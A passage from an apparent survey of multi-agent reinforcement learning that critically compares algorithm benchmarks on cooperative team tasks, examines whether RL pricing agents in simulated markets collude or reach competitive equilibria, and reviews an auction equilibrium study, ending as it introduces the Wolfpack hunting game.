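At the paper's γ of 0.99, cooperation is worthwhile only if d exceeds 0.09 for D = 0.10, 0.20 for D = 0.25 and 0.29 for D = 0.40. Exploration lowers d because it makes neighbours more random and so less responsive. Stronger exploration should therefore make cooperation stop being worthwhile at a smaller D, as it did in the experiment. The paper doesn't report whether the agents rewarded cooperation in this way, but the policy covers only 32 situations, so the researchers could check by listing its response to each one.

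To rule out randomness during testing as the cause of the decline, Weng and Lee repeated the test with what they call greedy agents. However, they report a temperature of 1, whereas greedy play corresponds to a temperature near 0. If the reported temperature is correct, the agents chose more randomly than in the main test, so the repeated test doesn't rule out randomness as the cause.

### Why sharing a network complicates independence

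Agents that share a network don't learn independently, although some studies call them independent. One agent's experience changes the behaviour of all of them, and they have the same learning rate and exploration schedule. In the Stag Hunt, two agents with one network and the same observations always hunt stag with the same probability, so one can't start out more willing than the other. Each update changes both the agent and its partner, but the update rule still treats the partner as part of the environment.

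Sharing can also rule out good outcomes, because agents with the same network and the same input must use the same action probabilities. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which a team earns 1 only if the first half of its members all choose one of two actions and the second half all choose the other. Separate policies can earn 1 every time, but agents with a shared policy can do no better than choose each action with equal probability. They then succeed with probability 2/2ⁿ for n agents, which is 50% for two agents and about 0.2% for ten.

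A simple remedy is to include each agent's identity in the input, as *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does. The agents can then learn different roles, but they still train the same weights. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) note that fully shared networks often produce uniform behaviour, and they let each agent adjust how strongly it uses different components of a common network. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures how much agents differ and periodically changes which of them share a network.

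All these designs assume that one developer controls every agent during training. Competing firms are unlikely to share their agents' experience or weights, so results from shared networks may not apply to agents they train separately.

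## What comparisons on team tasks have found

Researchers who compare learning algorithms on team tasks usually score them by the reward the team earns. This measures how well the agents cooperate, but not whether they have reached an equilibrium. Only one study described here, on predators and prey, also retrained some agents to see whether they could earn more reward by changing their policies.

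### Nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks in which all agents receive the same reward. Three were independent DQN, A2C and PPO, and two were versions of A2C and PPO with a centralised critic (MAA2C and MAPPO). VDN and QMIX extend DQN to teams by training the agents' action values together, so that they combine into one estimate of the team's return. The other two, MADDPG and COMA, have centralised critics that estimate the value of joint actions.

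The researchers tuned each algorithm on one task per environment with three seeds, then ran it on every task with five seeds. In the main results, all agents shared a network that received each agent's identity as an input. The score is the highest average return at any checkpoint, so a team that found a good policy and later lost it still scores well.

| Task | DQN | A2C | PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
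| Climbing game, 25 rounds | 195 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Speaker-Listener | −18.4 | −12.6 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −11.6 |
| Predators against a trained prey | 22.2 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| StarCraft, map 3s_vs_5z | 21.2 | 4.4 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| StarCraft, map MMM2 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, 15 by 15 grid, 3 agents | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.1 | 6.5 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.1 |
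| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 0.7 | 26.3 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.3 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 0.3 | 8.2 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.1 |

Centralised training did not prevent relative overgeneralisation in the climbing and penalty games. In the climbing game, every A2C and PPO run scored exactly 175, with or without a centralised critic. That is 7 points per round, the second-best equilibrium. DQN averaged 195, but its mean and spread match two runs at the best outcome of 11 points per round, one at 7 and two at 5. In the related penalty game, all nine algorithms earned about 2 points per round instead of 10 once the penalty for miscoordination was 25 or more.

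The algorithms differed most in the warehouse, where each robot sees only a 3 by 3 area and the team earns nothing until a robot delivers a requested shelf. DQN, VDN, QMIX, MADDPG and COMA, which all estimate the values of actions, learned almost nothing there. The four that did learn were A2C and PPO, each with and without centralised critics, which estimate only how good the current situation is. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that action values are hard to learn when rewards are so rare.

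They attribute DQN's poor results on tasks that need close coordination mainly to stale data in its replay buffer. Stale data can't fully explain the warehouse results, because COMA has no replay buffer and failed too. Independence doesn't seem to be the main problem in the larger foraging tasks either, because VDN and QMIX train the team jointly and did about as badly as DQN.

A2C, PPO and the other methods without a replay buffer also got ten times as many steps as the methods with one, 40 million against 4 million in the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues consider this fair because DQN reuses its data and simulated steps take little compute. COMA failed even with 40 million steps, so extra data isn't enough by itself, but DQN might have learned something with as many.

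Neither A2C nor PPO was better overall. PPO did much better in two of the three warehouse tasks, while A2C did better in most of the foraging tasks. In StarCraft, PPO scored 19.4 to A2C's 4.4 on one map, but 13.4 to A2C's 18.6 on the map used for tuning.

A centralised critic helped most when robots got in each other's way. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, it raised PPO's score from 31.8 to 49.4 and A2C's from 26.3 to 32.5. It made little difference with two robots, which rarely block the narrow passages, or in most foraging tasks, where each agent could already see the whole grid.

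### Independent PPO on StarCraft

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested independent PPO in StarCraft battles against the game's built-in AI at its hardest setting. Each agent's critic used only that agent's observations, although the agents shared network weights. PPO beat independent DQN on most maps and was more stable. It also matched or beat QMIX on several maps, including three difficult ones.

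The comparison with MAPPO looked even more favourable to independent learning. After 10 million steps on the map corridor, the median win rate was 80% for independent PPO and 0% for MAPPO. The corresponding rates were 60% and 9% on 6h_vs_8z, and 90% and 80% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. But the MAPPO figures came from another team's paper, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues adjusted PPO's settings for individual maps. When Papoudakis and colleagues ran both algorithms on corridor, independent PPO scored 18.0 and MAPPO 17.1, which is about the same. The 80-point gap therefore probably reflects differences in settings or code more than a general flaw in centralised critics.

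To find out why PPO did so well, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed its clipping. It then performed poorly on all six maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for the loss. They suggest that clipping helps agents cope with changing partners by blocking disastrous updates. The experiment is evidence that clipping matters in their implementation, but not necessarily for this reason, since clipping also made a large difference to the simulated robots described earlier, which had no partners. A better test would compare how much clipping helps when the partners are learning and when they are frozen.

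Independent PPO and several centralised methods failed in a grid version of the Stag Hunt with a penalty for hunting alone, so independent PPO's success on StarCraft doesn't mean it can escape bad equilibria. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft is easier because agents can break a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of simpler ones. This fits the firefighter experiment, in which most agents did better when they could watch each other choose.

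### Untuned DQN and PPO in seven games

Lee and colleagues compared DQN, PPO and a recurrent version of DQN (DRQN) with several centralised methods, first on four games in 2021 and then on seven in 2022. They ran five seeds per algorithm with untuned default settings. Agents shared a network except in the two games that mixed cooperation and competition.

In Simple Reference, two agents must each reach a target that only the other agent knows, so they have to communicate. DRQN averaged −52.8 and ordinary DQN −66.0. DRQN beat CommNet, a method with a built-in communication channel (−58.2), but trailed QMIX (−46.2), MAPPO (−38.0) and COMA (−36.6), so Lee and colleagues are generous in describing it as on a par with the centralised methods. Recurrence made almost no difference to MAPPO, whose recurrent version scored −36.8.

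In Space Invaders, where two players shoot aliens for a shared reward, recurrence seemed to lower scores. DQN scored 15.7 and its recurrent version, DRQN, scored 12.2, while MAPPO scored 22.5 and its recurrent version 16.2. The agents received the game's full memory as input, so they had little need to remember anything. They also had little need to coordinate, since the players can move through each other and each can shoot as many aliens as possible. DQN did about as well with a shared reward as with separate ones.

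In the 2021 version, DQN had a larger network than DRQN and three standard improvements that DRQN lacked. DRQN won in Simple Reference despite these disadvantages, so its win is stronger evidence for recurrence than the scores alone indicate. The same disadvantages could explain its loss in Space Invaders. The drop in MAPPO's score is better evidence that recurrence hurt, because its two versions differed mainly in the recurrent layer.

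PPO's result in Space Invaders is unclear because the 2022 results table lists PPO twice, with scores of 19.8 and 7.92. The higher score would put PPO ahead of DQN, but the lower one would put it well behind.

For the competitive games, the researchers played the trained algorithms against one another and counted a draw as a win for both sides. These results measure how well each algorithm plays against a particular set of opponents, not how close its play is to equilibrium. DRON is a version of DQN that also models its opponent.

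| Win rate | DQN | PPO | DRON | MADDPG | MAPPO | Recurrent MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 94% | 68% | 84% | 54% | 64% | 64% |
| Pong | 88% | 36% | 90% | 28% | 40% | 24% |
| Space War | 70% | 52% | 68% | 72% | 66% | 76% |

Lee and colleagues argue that Boxing and Pong mainly reward quick reactions, so information about the opponent adds little. Space War requires players to predict ricocheting missiles, which may be why recurrence helped there. Network size is another possible explanation for the results in Boxing and Pong. DQN and DRON, which took the top two places in both games, had layers of 512 and 256 units in the 2021 settings, while PPO, MAPPO and MADDPG had two layers of 64.

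When opponents in Pong shared one network, every algorithm except recurrent MAPPO did poorly unless the input included a label showing which paddle the network controlled. Recurrent MAPPO could infer its side from earlier observations.

### Scores that depend on the opponent

The two mixed games are harder to interpret because each algorithm trained both sides. In Simple Tag, three slow predators chase one faster prey. Every predator scores when any of them touches the prey, and the prey loses the same amount. The prey also loses points for leaving the playing area.

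| Algorithm | Each predator's score | Prey's score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.2 | −4.9 |
| PPO | 2.5 | −47.0 |
| MADDPG | 4.4 | −8.1 |
| MAPPO | 13.4 | −20.8 |
| Recurrent MAPPO | 14.0 | −16.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the independent predators didn't learn to cooperate. That may be right, but predators can also score low because the prey is good at escaping. With PPO, the predators gained only about 2.5 points each while the prey lost 47, so about 44 of the prey's lost points must have been penalties for leaving the area. A prey that keeps running out of bounds is hard to catch, even when the predators cooperate well.

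The results on Simple Adversary have a similar problem. In this task, two partners try to get close to a target while keeping an adversary away from it, and the adversary must guess the target's location from their movements. The partners scored 34.2 with PPO, 9.1 with MAPPO and 7.6 with DQN. PPO's score seems to contradict the conclusion that independent agents failed to cooperate.

The partners' reward is the adversary's distance from the target minus the closer partner's distance, and the adversary's reward is minus its own distance. We can therefore work out both distances from the rewards. Summed over an episode, they were 52.7 for PPO's adversary and 18.5 for its closer partner, compared with 18.2 and 10.6 for DQN's. PPO's partners were further from the target than DQN's, but they scored well because their adversary was so far away. Either they deceived it or it had learned badly.

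Playing one algorithm's predators against another's prey would help separate these explanations. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simpler game, with agents that used tables instead of neural networks. Two predators chased two prey on a 5 by 5 or 8 by 8 grid, and either predator could catch a prey alone. The researchers varied the agents' relative speeds and whether they could tire, and trained every combination for 200,000 episodes with ten seeds.

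One study compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, which keeps one table of values for all 25 joint actions of a two-agent team and learns from the team's total reward. Each centrally trained agent chose its action by averaging these values over its partner's possible actions. Teams trained with each algorithm played both roles, against opponents trained with either one.

Central learning did worse in both roles, with statistically significant losses in 22 of the 24 comparisons on the small grid and all 24 on the large one. Its predators took up to 18 steps longer to make two captures, and opponents caught its prey up to 24 steps sooner. Yet when both teams used the same algorithm on the large grid, captures were faster with central learning in five of six settings. Its predators looked better only because its prey were even worse, and scores in Simple Tag could mislead in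 the same way.

Atif and colleagues also measured coordination directly. They tested whether two predators caught more prey together than each would with a random partner, and whether they caught prey together or flanked them more often than random predators did. On the small grid, predators often reached a prey together but usually approached from the same side. Independently trained predators narrowly met the full standard in two settings, and centrally trained predators met it in none. On the large grid, no predators met the standard.

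Central learning helped more when both agents took the best joint action instead of averaging over what the partner might do. With fast, tireless prey on the small grid, this cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the large grid it made predators 6 to 15% slower, probably because in 80 to 94% of their visits to a state, they had never tried the joint action their table rated best there.

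This lack of experience also meant that a small programming choice determined which algorithm looked better. Most rewards were negative and all values started at zero, so untried actions tied for the highest value. In the usual code, independent learners broke ties by taking the first action on the list, a move to the right, while central learners chose at random. With that code, independent learners made captures faster on the large grid in five of six settings, but when both algorithms broke ties at random, central learners were faster in five of the six.

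Atif and colleagues also checked for equilibrium by freezing independently trained predators and training new prey against them. On the small grid with tireless agents, the new prey survived 11 to 47 steps longer than the originals, so the original teams had not reached an equilibrium. In the other settings the test was inconclusive because the new prey were still improving.

The study didn't include hunts that require two predators, so its results provide little evidence about them. Exact ties are also rare in neural networks, so the tie-breaking problem may not affect deep learners. But a deep learner can assign a high value to a joint action it has rarely tried.

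### What newer benchmarks add

Recent results on centralised critics are still mixed. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources across a network, MAPPO scored −5.7 and independent PPO −17.8, but the service they provided differed much less, by about 16%. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, independent PPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, while QMIX beat independent DQN in several. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) tested 16 algorithms in games with partly conflicting interests and found that the better approach depended on the game. It suggests that centralised training can disrupt reciprocal cooperation that independent agents discover gradually.

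The clearest recent comparison is *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). They tuned PPO and MAPPO, with and without recurrence, on 37 cooperative scenarios, using ten seeds and a separate network for each agent. They compared the two algorithms in 32 scenarios, excluding five where every agent could see everything. MAPPO's median advantage was positive in 29 of the 32, though often tiny. The exceptions were one StarCraft-like battle, one cooking task and the card game Hanabi.

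Their results also support the benefit of recurrence in Simple Reference, where it improved the score by a median of 6.5 points, compared with 2.0 for a centralised critic. Recurrence helped MAPPO too, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' suggestion that a centralised critic makes memory unnecessary in this task. In all 15 particle-world and StarCraft-like scenarios, the median gain from recurrence was larger than that from centralising the critic.

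Some leading benchmarks leave out independent learners. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 algorithms, all with some centralised training. Several that had led on StarCraft and simulated football did worse than standard methods on fully cooperative tasks. So even among centralised methods, a ranking from StarCraft may not hold on warehouse or kitchen tasks.

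### Which differences hold up

PPO's poor results in Lee and colleagues' games are weak evidence against the algorithm. Lee and colleagues say that PPO is very sensitive to its settings, and it did much better in studies that tuned it. The results from their games show that untuned PPO is unreliable, but not that DQN is better suited to learning alongside other agents.

DQN's failure in the warehouse is harder to dismiss because Papoudakis and colleagues tuned it for that environment, and the gap was far larger than the variation between runs. Parameter sharing probably didn't cause the failure, since sharing generally improved results, especially where rewards were rare. But DQN trained for a tenth of the steps that A2C and PPO received, and the warehouse tasks had very rare rewards, so the finding is limited to those conditions. DQN was competitive on StarCraft and beat both A2C and PPO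 at catching a trained prey.

A centralised critic also tends to give an advantage, though there are exceptions. The advantage appeared in the warehouse with five seeds and shared networks, and in Tessera and colleagues' study across many more tasks with ten seeds and separate networks. Ten seeds can provide much stronger evidence than five. If one algorithm wins all five paired runs, an exact two-sided signed-rank test gives p = 0.06, whereas winning all ten gives p = 0.002.

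Many of these tasks may not test coordination very well, though. In Tessera and colleagues' study, agents benefited from memory in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, so in most of the others they could do about as well by reacting to what they currently saw. Even where agents do need to coordinate, two algorithms that earn the same team reward may differ in how well their agents work together. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a task in which agents choose jobs at different locations. If several agents choose the same job, all but the nearest lose a turn. They found that teams with nearly identical returns could coordinate quite differently, and that penalising these clashes changed the agents' behaviour with little effect on their return.

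## Which algorithms reach competitive prices in simulated markets

Researchers can score simulated markets more easily than most team tasks because they can calculate in advance what sellers earn when they compete and the most they could earn together. Cooperation between sellers is collusion, so customers are better off when sellers reach the equilibrium instead. Unless stated otherwise, equilibrium below means the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

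### From competitive profit to monopoly profit

In Bertrand competition, sellers set prices at the same time, customers respond, and each seller's reward is its profit. Many experiments use two sellers and logit demand, in which customers favour the cheaper seller but don't all switch to it. In the standard version, each unit costs 1 to make and seller i sells

dᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂))),

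where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. At equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 per round. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.925, the monopoly price, and earn 0.337 each.

The normalised profit gain places a seller's actual profit π between the equilibrium profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

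If both sellers charge 1.70, for example, each earns 0.304, so Δ = (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71. This price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but the sellers get 71% of the possible gain in profit.

The game resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one seller charges the monopoly price and the other charges the competitive price, the first earns 0.118 and the second earns 0.368. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, sellers that react to past prices can sustain high prices by threatening to punish price cuts.

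### Four algorithms in three markets

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) compared tabular Q-learning, DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Soft actor-critic learns from a replay buffer, as DQN does, but trains a randomised policy. Both sellers used the same algorithm, learned separately and saw both prices from the previous round. Each setting had 50 runs, and each run lasted 2 million rounds for tabular Q-learning and 200,000 for the deep methods.

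Besides a market with logit demand, the study included one for identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer, and a variant of it in which neither seller can supply more than 0.6 units. In the last two markets, production is free, customers want 1 − p units at price p, and the monopoly price is 0.5. Deng and colleagues took 0 as the competitive price in both. The table gives the average profit gain of the two sellers.

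| Algorithm | Available prices | Identical products | Limited capacity | Logit demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 15 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Soft actor-critic | Any in range | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| DQN | 15 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| PPO, discrete | 15 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| PPO, continuous | Any in range | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.01 |

In Deng and colleagues' simulations, tabular Q-learning earned the most in every market and continuous PPO earned the least. Under logit demand, they classified 76% of continuous PPO runs as competitive, compared with 40% for discrete PPO, 38% for DQN, 12% for soft actor-critic and none for tabular Q-learning. However, they classified every DQN and PPO run in the capacity-limited market as collusive, as well as every discrete PPO run with identical products.

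Those last two results probably reflect the benchmark more than the algorithms. If the 15 prices are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the lowest price above cost is 1/14, or about 0.07. With identical products, two sellers charging 1/14 are at an equilibrium, because a seller that charges more sells nothing and the only lower price is zero. Their profit gain is 0.27, the same as discrete PPO's average, yet this outcome counts as collusion under the study's criteria.

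In the capacity-limited market, a price of 0 isn't an equilibrium. If both sellers charge 0, either can earn 0.04 instead of nothing by raising its price to 0.2 and selling 0.2 units to customers its rival can't supply. With the 15 available prices, the only equilibrium in which neither seller randomises has both charging 2/14, for a profit gain of 0.49. DQN and discrete PPO averaged 0.48. When sellers can choose any price, they randomise at equilibrium and have an expected gain of 0.32, close to continuous PPO's 0.38.

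Measured against these equilibria, both versions of PPO were close to competitive play in all three markets, and DQN was close in two. These results are averages, so they don't prove that each run reached equilibrium. Tabular Q-learning and soft actor-critic still earned well above the equilibrium level in all three markets.

### New rivals exploit the Q-learners

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) found a similar ranking in a follow-up, *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which used 20 runs per setting. Under logit demand, profit gains were about 0.6 for tabular Q-learning, 0.1 for DQN and 0 for PPO. Even DQN's 0.1 may be an equilibrium result, because the 15 prices in this market are about 0.04 apart, and two sellers are at an equilibrium with a gain of 0.12 when both charge the first price above 1.473.

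The researchers also froze Q-learners that had trained together and paired each with a new DQN or PPO seller. The frozen sellers kept charging 1.75 to 1.80, while the new sellers settled at about 1.60. The new sellers' profit gains were mostly above 1, and the Q-learners' were around 0.

This is close to what we would expect if the Q-learners hardly reacted. Against a rival that always charges 1.80, the most profitable price is 1.61, which gives a gain of 1.23 and leaves the rival with 0.02. The experiment is in effect the retraining check described earlier, and shows that the Q-learners' policies were not an equilibrium, even in the repeated game.

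### Why PPO and DQN priced high in another simulation

In contrast, *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) found that sellers using deep methods ended with prices above the competitive level in every setting tested. The study simulated three or five sellers, all using PPO or all using DQN, for 10,000 episodes of 365 rounds, with five runs per setting. The average profit gain exceeded 1. Prices also rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of collaboration.

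In the study's simulated markets, customers either all bought from the cheapest seller, spread across sellers with a preference for lower prices, or did something in between. The study used 1.01, just above the cost of 1, as the competitive price in all three cases, but this is reasonable only when all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose three sellers charge 1.01 and customers spread out. Each sells to about 33 customers and earns 0.33. A seller that alone raises its price to 1.50 keeps about 20 customers and earns 10. Selfish sellers would therefore raise their prices above 1.01 without any collusion.

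Gains can exceed 1 when sellers charge different prices. In one example, sellers charged 1.01, 1.75 and 1.75 and earned 0.66, 12.46 and 12.46, a total of 25.58, which is slightly more than the monopoly profit of 25. These figures fit a rule in which the lowest price determines how many people buy, but many of them then buy from the more expensive sellers, which a monopolist charging a single price could not achieve.

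The sawtooth may come from the way sellers change their prices. An agent chooses an adjustment a from seven options between −2 and 2, and its next price is ln(1 + e^(p + a)), where p is its current price. Choosing "no change" at 1.01 therefore raises the price to 1.32, and none of the seven options can hold a price steady between 0.15 and 2.03. If the simulation follows the formula as printed, sellers couldn't stay at the competitive price, and we would expect slow climbs followed by sharp cuts.

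The results with fully price-sensitive customers are harder to dismiss, because 1.01 is a sensible benchmark in that case. In one round, two sellers charged 2.00 and sold nothing while the third charged 1.50 and earned the whole monopoly profit. The sellers could have been taking turns, but the study didn't test whether a seller would gain by undercutting.

### Comparing the explanations

Soft actor-critic gives the most consistent results across studies. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained it for 50,000 rounds in the standard logit market, with 100 runs. The average profit gain was about 0.30, almost the same as the 0.29 that Deng and colleagues found after 200,000 rounds. Frick's agents maximised average rather than discounted profit, but this seems to have made little difference here.

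The PPO results still conflict when demand is the same. Frick reports in a footnote that PPO reached gains above 0.80 within about 5,000 rounds, whereas Deng and colleagues found gains near 0. Training length could explain the difference, since Deng and colleagues trained their PPO sellers for about 40 times as many rounds, and Frick's may have been in an early phase. Deng and colleagues' tuning may also have favoured competitive outcomes, because they chose the deep methods' learning rates and discount factors by how quickly one agent reached the competitive price against a rival fixed at that price.

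Deng and colleagues point to exploration to explain why tabular Q-learning prices so high. In DQN and tabular Q-learning, exploration may fade before the agents have found a better price, whereas PPO's policy stays random. Training length can't easily explain the high prices, because tabular Q-learning had ten times as many rounds as the deep methods.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) gives some theoretical support for this. In its model, sellers that use identical deterministic algorithms always end up at seemingly collusive prices, while sellers that keep making random choices don't in the long run. Identical algorithms tend to try the same prices at the same time. Without random choices to break this pattern, each seller in the logit market finds that the monopoly price earns 0.337 and the competitive price 0.223, but never learns that it would earn 0.368 if it alone undercut the monopoly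 price.

Randomness can't fully explain PPO's lower prices, because soft actor-critic also has a randomised policy and still priced higher. Prices can also rise above the competitive level when sellers experiment independently. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds this among sellers that repeatedly fit a faulty model of demand and choose the best price under it. Their prices become correlated and rise even though they never punish each other. To isolate the effect of exploration, researchers would have to vary it within one algorithm, which neither of Deng and colleagues' comparisons did.

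### Telling collusion from a failure to learn

A high profit gain isn't enough to show collusion. Frick notes that sellers choosing prices uniformly at random would have a profit gain of about 0.40, more than the trained agents averaged. Sellers may also charge high prices because they haven't learned that undercutting pays.

The usual test for collusion is to force one seller to cut its price. Frick switched learning off, let the two sellers settle for 50 rounds, and then for one round made one of them charge whatever price was most profitable given its rival's last price. Both then returned to their learned policies. If the sellers are colluding, the rival should respond with a price low enough to make the cut unprofitable, and prices should later recover.

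The price cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. In those cases, the rival typically punished the cut for one round, and both sellers then raised their prices gradually. Of the one-round cuts that were unprofitable, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five rounds. Frick found that PPO set high prices whatever its rival did, so those prices didn't depend on the threat of punishment.

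The 36% is an imperfect measure of collusion, however. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of cuts were unprofitable. A seller near the competitive price has little to gain from changing its price, so a cut can be unprofitable even without collusion. Many of the profitable cuts barely raised profit. The median gain across all cases was about 0.003% of profit over 100 rounds, or 0.3% of one round's profit.

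Punishment is also hard to recognise from prices alone. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) forces one seller to the competitive price and counts a rival's cut within five rounds as evidence of cooperation. But *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, points out that cutting a price in response to a cut may just be the selfish best response. In the logit market, suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.61. A rival that cares only about the next round would drop to 1.53. A convincing punishment would have to go below 1.53, and the rival would give up some profit by doing so.

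The return to high prices after a cut is also ambiguous. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) forced price rises as well as cuts, and suggests that agents may return to their usual price after any disturbance. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the cut and recovery in pairs of tabular Q-learners that had trained together. In the frozen policies, they found that the supposed punishment deterred only a deviation that no profit-maximising seller would choose. They conclude that high prices survived because the agents never tried the profitable deviations. Deng and colleagues' newcomers tried such deviations and made a profit.

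### What sellers base their prices on

A seller can punish a rival's price cut only if it can detect the cut. Deng and colleagues (2025) varied what tabular Q-learners saw in a simulated market with logit demand. Sellers that saw only their own last one or two prices settled near the competitive price, while those that saw their own last three charged more. Sellers that also saw their rival's past prices stayed above the competitive level, but charged less as their memory grew from one round to three.

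That last trend may reflect a lack of training. With 15 possible prices for each seller, an agent that remembers one round faces 15² = 225 situations and needs a table of 3,375 values. An agent that remembers three rounds faces more than 11 million situations and needs about 171 million values. In a million rounds of training, it can update less than 1% of that table. DQN and PPO, which don't need a separate entry for every situation, were much less sensitive to what they observed.

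Hiding rivals' prices made little difference in Schlechtinger and colleagues' simulation, where sellers still charged high prices. This is consistent with the problems in the simulation's benchmark and price formula, which don't depend on what sellers see. Giving sellers more information doesn't necessarily restore competition either. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learners that could see changes in demand still kept prices above the competitive level.

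*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) shows mathematically that how the observed state changes can determine whether sellers learn the equilibrium. In its model, two sellers choose how much to produce. The market price is then randomly high or low, and a low price is more likely when total output is larger. Each seller uses an actor-critic version of Q-learning, and its policy depends on a state with only two possible values.

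Near the one-round equilibrium, a small change in one seller's output leads the other to adjust, which leads to a further adjustment by the first. The sellers can learn the equilibrium if these adjustments shrink, but not if they grow. Write b for the change in a seller's best output, looking only at the current round, when its rival produces one more unit. Let D_A and D_B be the extra changes that arise in the two states, A and B, because output today affects the state tomorrow. In the markets Possnig considers, b is between −1 and 0, and the equilibrium is unstable when

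|b + D_A + D_B| > 1.

If the state is only the last market price, D_A and D_B cancel out. With b = −0.5, the sum has size 0.5, so the sellers can learn the equilibrium.

Possnig contrasts this with a "direction-switching" state, which flips between A and B after a low price and stays the same after a high one. D_A and D_B are then equal and add up. If each is 0.8, the sum is 1.1, and the sellers won't settle at the equilibrium.

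This state can also support collusion. The sellers produce little in state A and a lot in state B. In A, producing more makes a low price more likely, which would move both sellers to B, where profits are lower. In B, producing less makes a high price more likely, which would keep them in B. In a numerical example, sellers that started near the one-round equilibrium moved towards a collusive one.

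Both kinds of state hold one bit, so they don't differ in the amount of memory. Possnig's proof assumes that both sellers see the same state and accurately estimate the value of their actions, and collusion under the direction-switching state also depends on how demand responds to output. We therefore can't use the result to predict what DQN or PPO will do, but it shows that a description of an experiment should specify what sellers remember about the last round.

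### An auction where the equilibrium price is the highest possible

*Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (Graf, Zobernig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sellers in an auction reach an equilibrium, not whether they compete. The agents used DDPG, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer and a policy that outputs one exact bid, with random noise added to the bid for exploration. Two firms could each supply 50 units at a cost of 20 per unit, and buyers wanted 70 units at any price up to 100. The lower bidder sold all 50 units, the higher bidder sold the other 20, and both received the higher bid for each unit.

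The higher bidder maximizes its profit by bidding 100, earning (100 − 20) × 20 = 1,600. If it undercut a rival bidding p, it would sell 50 units at price p and earn 50(p − 20), which is more than 1,600 only if p is above 52. So at equilibrium, one firm bids 100 and the other bids 52 or less.

Buyers then pay the maximum price for every unit, and the firms earn the highest possible joint profit, 5,600. Because equilibrium profit equals monopoly profit, the profit gain is undefined, and a firm that reaches equilibrium is not pricing competitively.

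The best setup used layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the networks. With it, about 100% of 100 runs ended at an equilibrium when the agents had no memory, and about 98% did when they could see the previous round's bids. Memory had a larger effect on tuning. The researchers tried 169 combinations of actor and critic learning rates, with ten runs each, and fewer worked reliably when the agents saw past bids. Agents with memory also kept undercutting each other for longer before they settled.

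But more memory helped when the agents used batch normalisation, another form of rescaling. Seeing past bids then raised the success rate from about 77% to 92%.

Graf and colleagues also ran an auction in which either firm could supply the whole market, so the equilibrium was for both to bid their cost of 20. The agents approached this competitive price, but some runs took around 100,000 rounds, whereas well-tuned agents in the capacity-limited auction took at most 20,000. The size of the replay buffer and the rate at which exploration noise faded mattered most, and a buffer that was too large or too small slowed the agents down.

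## When cooperative hunting emerges

Researchers cannot calculate benchmarks in advance for a hunt across a grid, as they can for a simulated market, because the hunt's payoffs depend on how well the agents have learned to chase. Most hunting studies therefore measure cooperation by counting how often agents catch prey together or how often their hunts succeed, and few test for equilibrium.

### Wolfpack

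Leibo and colleagues designed the hunting game Wolfpack alongside Gathering in 2017. Two wolves chase one prey around a grid. When a wolf touches the prey, both wolves receive a reward, r_team, if the other wolf is within a set distance, the capture radius. Otherwise the capturing wolf receives a smaller reward, r_lone, and its partner gets nothing. The team reward is larger on the premise that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers.

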